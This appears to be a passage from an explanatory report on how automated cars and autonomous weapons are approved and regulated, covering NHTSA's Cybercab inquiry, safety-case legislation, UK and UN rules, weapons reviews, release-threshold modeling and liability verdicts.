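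An examiner deciding whether to approve a car before it is used can't demand crash statistics, because those come only from cars already in service. The examiner can instead review the safety case, test the car in difficult situations, and permit a small fleet before a large one.

### The Cybercab inquiry

On 3 September 2026, the day the Cybercab entered commercial service, NHTSA began an inquiry into how Tesla had certified the car. The agency's notice covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, although Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* puts the fleet at only a few dozen.

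Tesla told NHTSA that the Cybercab complied with all "applicable" standards, and the dispute is largely about which standards apply. The federal brake standard requires a foot control, which the Cybercab does not have. If that standard applies, the car appears not to comply.

On 10 September, NHTSA issued a special order requiring Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla faces penalties of up to $139 million if it doesn't answer fully and truthfully. In one request, NHTSA asks which standards Tesla considers inapplicable to a car without a driver. Lambert expects Tesla to defend itself mainly by arguing that some standards don't apply, since they were written on the assumption that a person would be driving.

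NHTSA's own plans can support either side. The agency is working on eight changes to its standards, and in June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, as Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports. Tesla could argue that the regulator itself thinks a driverless car doesn't need a pedal. But NHTSA would not need to drop a requirement that didn't apply to such cars, and it states that the existing standards remain in force until the work is complete. NHTSA seems to have the stronger case.

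The order also requires Tesla to say whether it used temporary controls to certify the car. If Tesla fitted a pedal for the tests and then removed it, the company may have broken a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment.

Tesla could have asked for an exemption, as Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox did. NHTSA closed its inquiry into Zoox's certification in August 2025, and Zoox began commercial service in July 2026 under a temporary exemption. But an exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. That limit would seriously restrict Tesla, which wants to mass-produce its robotaxi.

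NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline to respond from 30 September to 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla answered but marked the entire file as confidential. As of 6 November, outsiders could not assess even Tesla's legal argument, and the agency had not announced a finding. Koopman told International Business Times that regulators might take years to resolve a creative reading of the rules while Tesla kept operating.

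The inquiry won't settle whether the Cybercab drives safely, because Tesla could win or lose over the pedal regardless of how good its software is. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) notes that Tesla and the Trump administration both want to remove barriers to automated vehicles but may disagree about how quickly.

### Safety cases in Congress

Two bills in the House of Representatives would bring safety cases into federal law. One of them, the SELF DRIVE Act, would have manufacturers certify their own systems against a safety case and would raise the cap on exempt vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000. A subcommittee passed the bill 12 to 11 in February 2026, and the bill was waiting for the full committee in May, according to Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026). A rival Senate bill, the Stay in Your Lane Act,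 would make manufacturers define an operational design domain and prohibit them from operating outside it.

The other House bill concerns driverless trucks. According to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, manufacturers would have to present a safety case showing that their trucks were at least as safe as human-driven ones. It would have to cover hazards, cybersecurity, and specific skills such as recognising school buses. The Department of Transportation would have two years to write the detailed standard.

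A safety case is much less useful if nobody independent checks it. FreightWaves' *Congress Wants to Put Driverless 80,000-Pound Trucks on the Road* reports that the largest association of small trucking businesses made this objection to the SELF DRIVE Act in March. The objection is sound, even though the association has a commercial interest in keeping human drivers, because a company that certifies its own argument has little reason to search hard for reasons it might be wrong.

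The draft text of the SELF DRIVE Act would replace the 2021 crash-reporting order with a national database that includes quarterly mileage in commercial service, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*. If the public could see those figures, outsiders could calculate crash rates for companies that don't publish their mileage.

### California, Britain and the United Nations

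California requires approval in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment, and a company needs further permission from the state's utilities regulator to charge passengers. The state can also withdraw a permit quickly. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, 22 days after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco and two weeks before Cruise issued its recall. A 2024 state law allows police to report a driverless car's traffic violations to the department from July 2026, because there is no driver to ticket.

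Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can be authorised as self-driving only if it drives at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. The company behind it becomes responsible for how it drives, and a person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for most driving offences while the system is in control. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

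Many countries outside North America accept vehicle approvals under shared UN regulations. Since 2021, UN Regulation 157 has covered systems that take over driving in a motorway lane, at first up to 60 kilometres per hour and later up to 130. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed a draft regulation for automated driving in general and sent it to its parent body for a vote in June. The draft combines a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after release. A company organised like Uber's test division in 2018 should fail such an audit before its cars reach the road.

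### Rules for weapons

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts similar reviews. Lawyers ask whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at military targets and limit its effects.

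A legal review is a poor safeguard against fratricide. Mistaking a friendly jet for a missile does not make a Patriot an unlawful weapon, and its error rate depends on how many friendly aircraft are nearby, which the lawyers can't know in advance. If the software is learned, the lawyers also have to decide how large an update must be to require another review.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, adds requirements for autonomous weapons. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must verify the software and test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an adversary who adapts. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

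The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. A commander who switches a battery to automatic mode because missiles are approaching may have exercised appropriate judgment. The directive also exempts some weapons from the senior review, including supervised systems, such as Patriot and Phalanx, that defend bases and ships against fast or massed attacks. The exemption is understandable because these weapons are familiar and have little time to respond, but the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 involved a weapon in this category. Exempt weapons must still undergo testing and legal review, so safety depends heavily on whether anyone acts on bad test results, which the Army failed to do before the 2003 war.

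An approval can also become outdated when the mission changes. Kahn and colleagues recommend that organisations regularly review their policies for automated systems and update them as the technology changes. Such a review might have identified the risk of using a system designed to defend against massed attacks in airspace full of friendly jets.

International rules on autonomous weapons are further away. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks work by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Their mandate ends with a report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, and the Secretary-General has called for a binding treaty by 2026. Many states favour banning autonomous weapons that nobody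 can use lawfully and limiting the targets, area and duration of the rest. Air-defence systems could probably operate under such limits, since their targets are mostly machines and they usually defend a fixed place.

### How safe a car should be before release

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared allowing automated cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. It modeled both policies in hundreds of possible futures, which differed in how fast people adopted the cars and how fast the cars improved. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of these futures in the short term and in all of them in the long term, in some cases more than half a million.

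Releasing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers can save more lives than waiting for them to improve, as a simplified example shows. About 36,700 people die on American roads each year. If automated cars drove a tenth of all miles, human drivers would have caused about 3,670 deaths a year over that distance. Suppose the cars are 10% safer than human drivers for the first five years, saving 367 lives a year, and 50% safer for the next five, saving 1,835 a year. Releasing them immediately would then save about 11,000 more lives than waiting ten years, until they are 90% safer.

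Critics reply that the average doesn't show who dies. In this example, the cars that are 10% safer are still involved in about 3,300 deaths a year. If they make entirely different mistakes from human drivers, those 3,300 people would have lived under human driving, while the 3,670 people who are saved don't know it. The new victims might also be mostly pedestrians or children. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that a lower average is not enough if a car drives negligently or shifts risk onto vulnerable people. Years without a crash don't excuse a driver who passes a stopped school bus, and it is reasonable to hold a company to the same rule.

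People may also lose trust in the technology. Suppose that in the same example, a shocking crash after three years leads to a ten-year ban. By the time of the ban, early release has saved about 1,100 lives. When the cars return in year 14, early release is 8,800 lives behind the cautious policy, which would have started in year 11 and saved about 9,900 people by then. On these numbers, waiting is better only if the chance of such a ban is above about 56%. That seems high, but the risk is real, since Cruise's driverless service ended after one crash and the company's handling of it.

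The most practical objection to releasing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers is that nobody can tell when a new car has reached that point, since it would take billions of miles to show even a 20% reduction in deaths. A regulator who tried to apply this threshold might release some cars that were more dangerous than human drivers. This is a reason to start with small fleets at low speeds and expand as evidence about injuries accumulates. In the cities where Waymo has driven most, its crash record is already well over 10% better than that of human drivers, so the argument now matters mainly for newer companies and for new conditions such as snow.

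### Speed and human control in weapons

The argument for letting a weapon fire by itself is strongest when a missile is seconds away, because waiting for a person may mean not firing in time. Military planners add that an enemy who automates will act faster, and that jamming can cut the link to a human operator. The argument for human control is that a person may have information the software lacks, such as that friendly jets are due back, and that somebody should be responsible for a decision to kill. Which argument is stronger depends partly on the target, since waiting for confirmation may make little difference against a slow drone but leave too little time to stop a ballistic missile.

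In early 2026, Anthropic, which makes the general-purpose Claude AI models, had a contract with the Pentagon but refused to allow the models' use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement on 26 February that frontier AI systems were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence.

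The Pentagon replied that it did not want to build weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it must be free to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

Amodei's main claim about weapons was technical, while the Pentagon's reply was mostly about whether a supplier or the government should set the limits. Neither side published failure rates for a frontier model in control of a weapon. Such a model is very different from the software in a Patriot, whose rules engineers can read, so the Patriot's long service is weak evidence of whether the newer technology is ready. The testing that Directive 3000.09 requires would settle the technical question better than a contract clause or a general assurance that the use is lawful.

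### Who is held responsible

The operator was the only person convicted over the Tempe crash. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with members of the victim's family soon after the crash.

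The NTSB also named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it traced the contributing failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Those findings could not have helped the family in court, because US law bars using the agency's reports in civil suits for damages. The outcome put most of the public blame on the operator, whose attention was predictably going to fail, and gave other companies little legal reason to design for that failure.

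A Florida case had a different result. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot went through a T-junction in Key Largo after its driver bent down to look for a dropped phone. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. The driver admitted fault, but in August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in early 2026.

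The Benavides verdict shows that a warning to pay attention may not protect a company that could have foreseen drivers ignoring it. A payment of this size also gives manufacturers a reason to restrict where their systems work and to monitor drivers better. But the verdict does not make a manufacturer liable whenever a driver misuses its software, and juries in other cases may decide differently.

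The law in much of the United States is still unsettled on who is liable when a car has no driver, though the company is the obvious party to sue. The federal truck bill would give the manufacturer the duties of a human driver while the truck drives itself but leave liability to the courts, as FreightWaves explains. Britain's act is clearer because it requires a responsible company to be named before the car goes into service.

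Weapons makers face much less pressure from lawsuits than carmakers do. American service members generally cannot sue their government for service-related injuries, and contractors have strong legal protection when they build what the military specified. Families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that worked on Aegis, but a federal appeals court rejected the case in 1992 because the shootdown happened during combat. The United States later paid the families $61.8 million in a settlement with Iran, without admitting liability.
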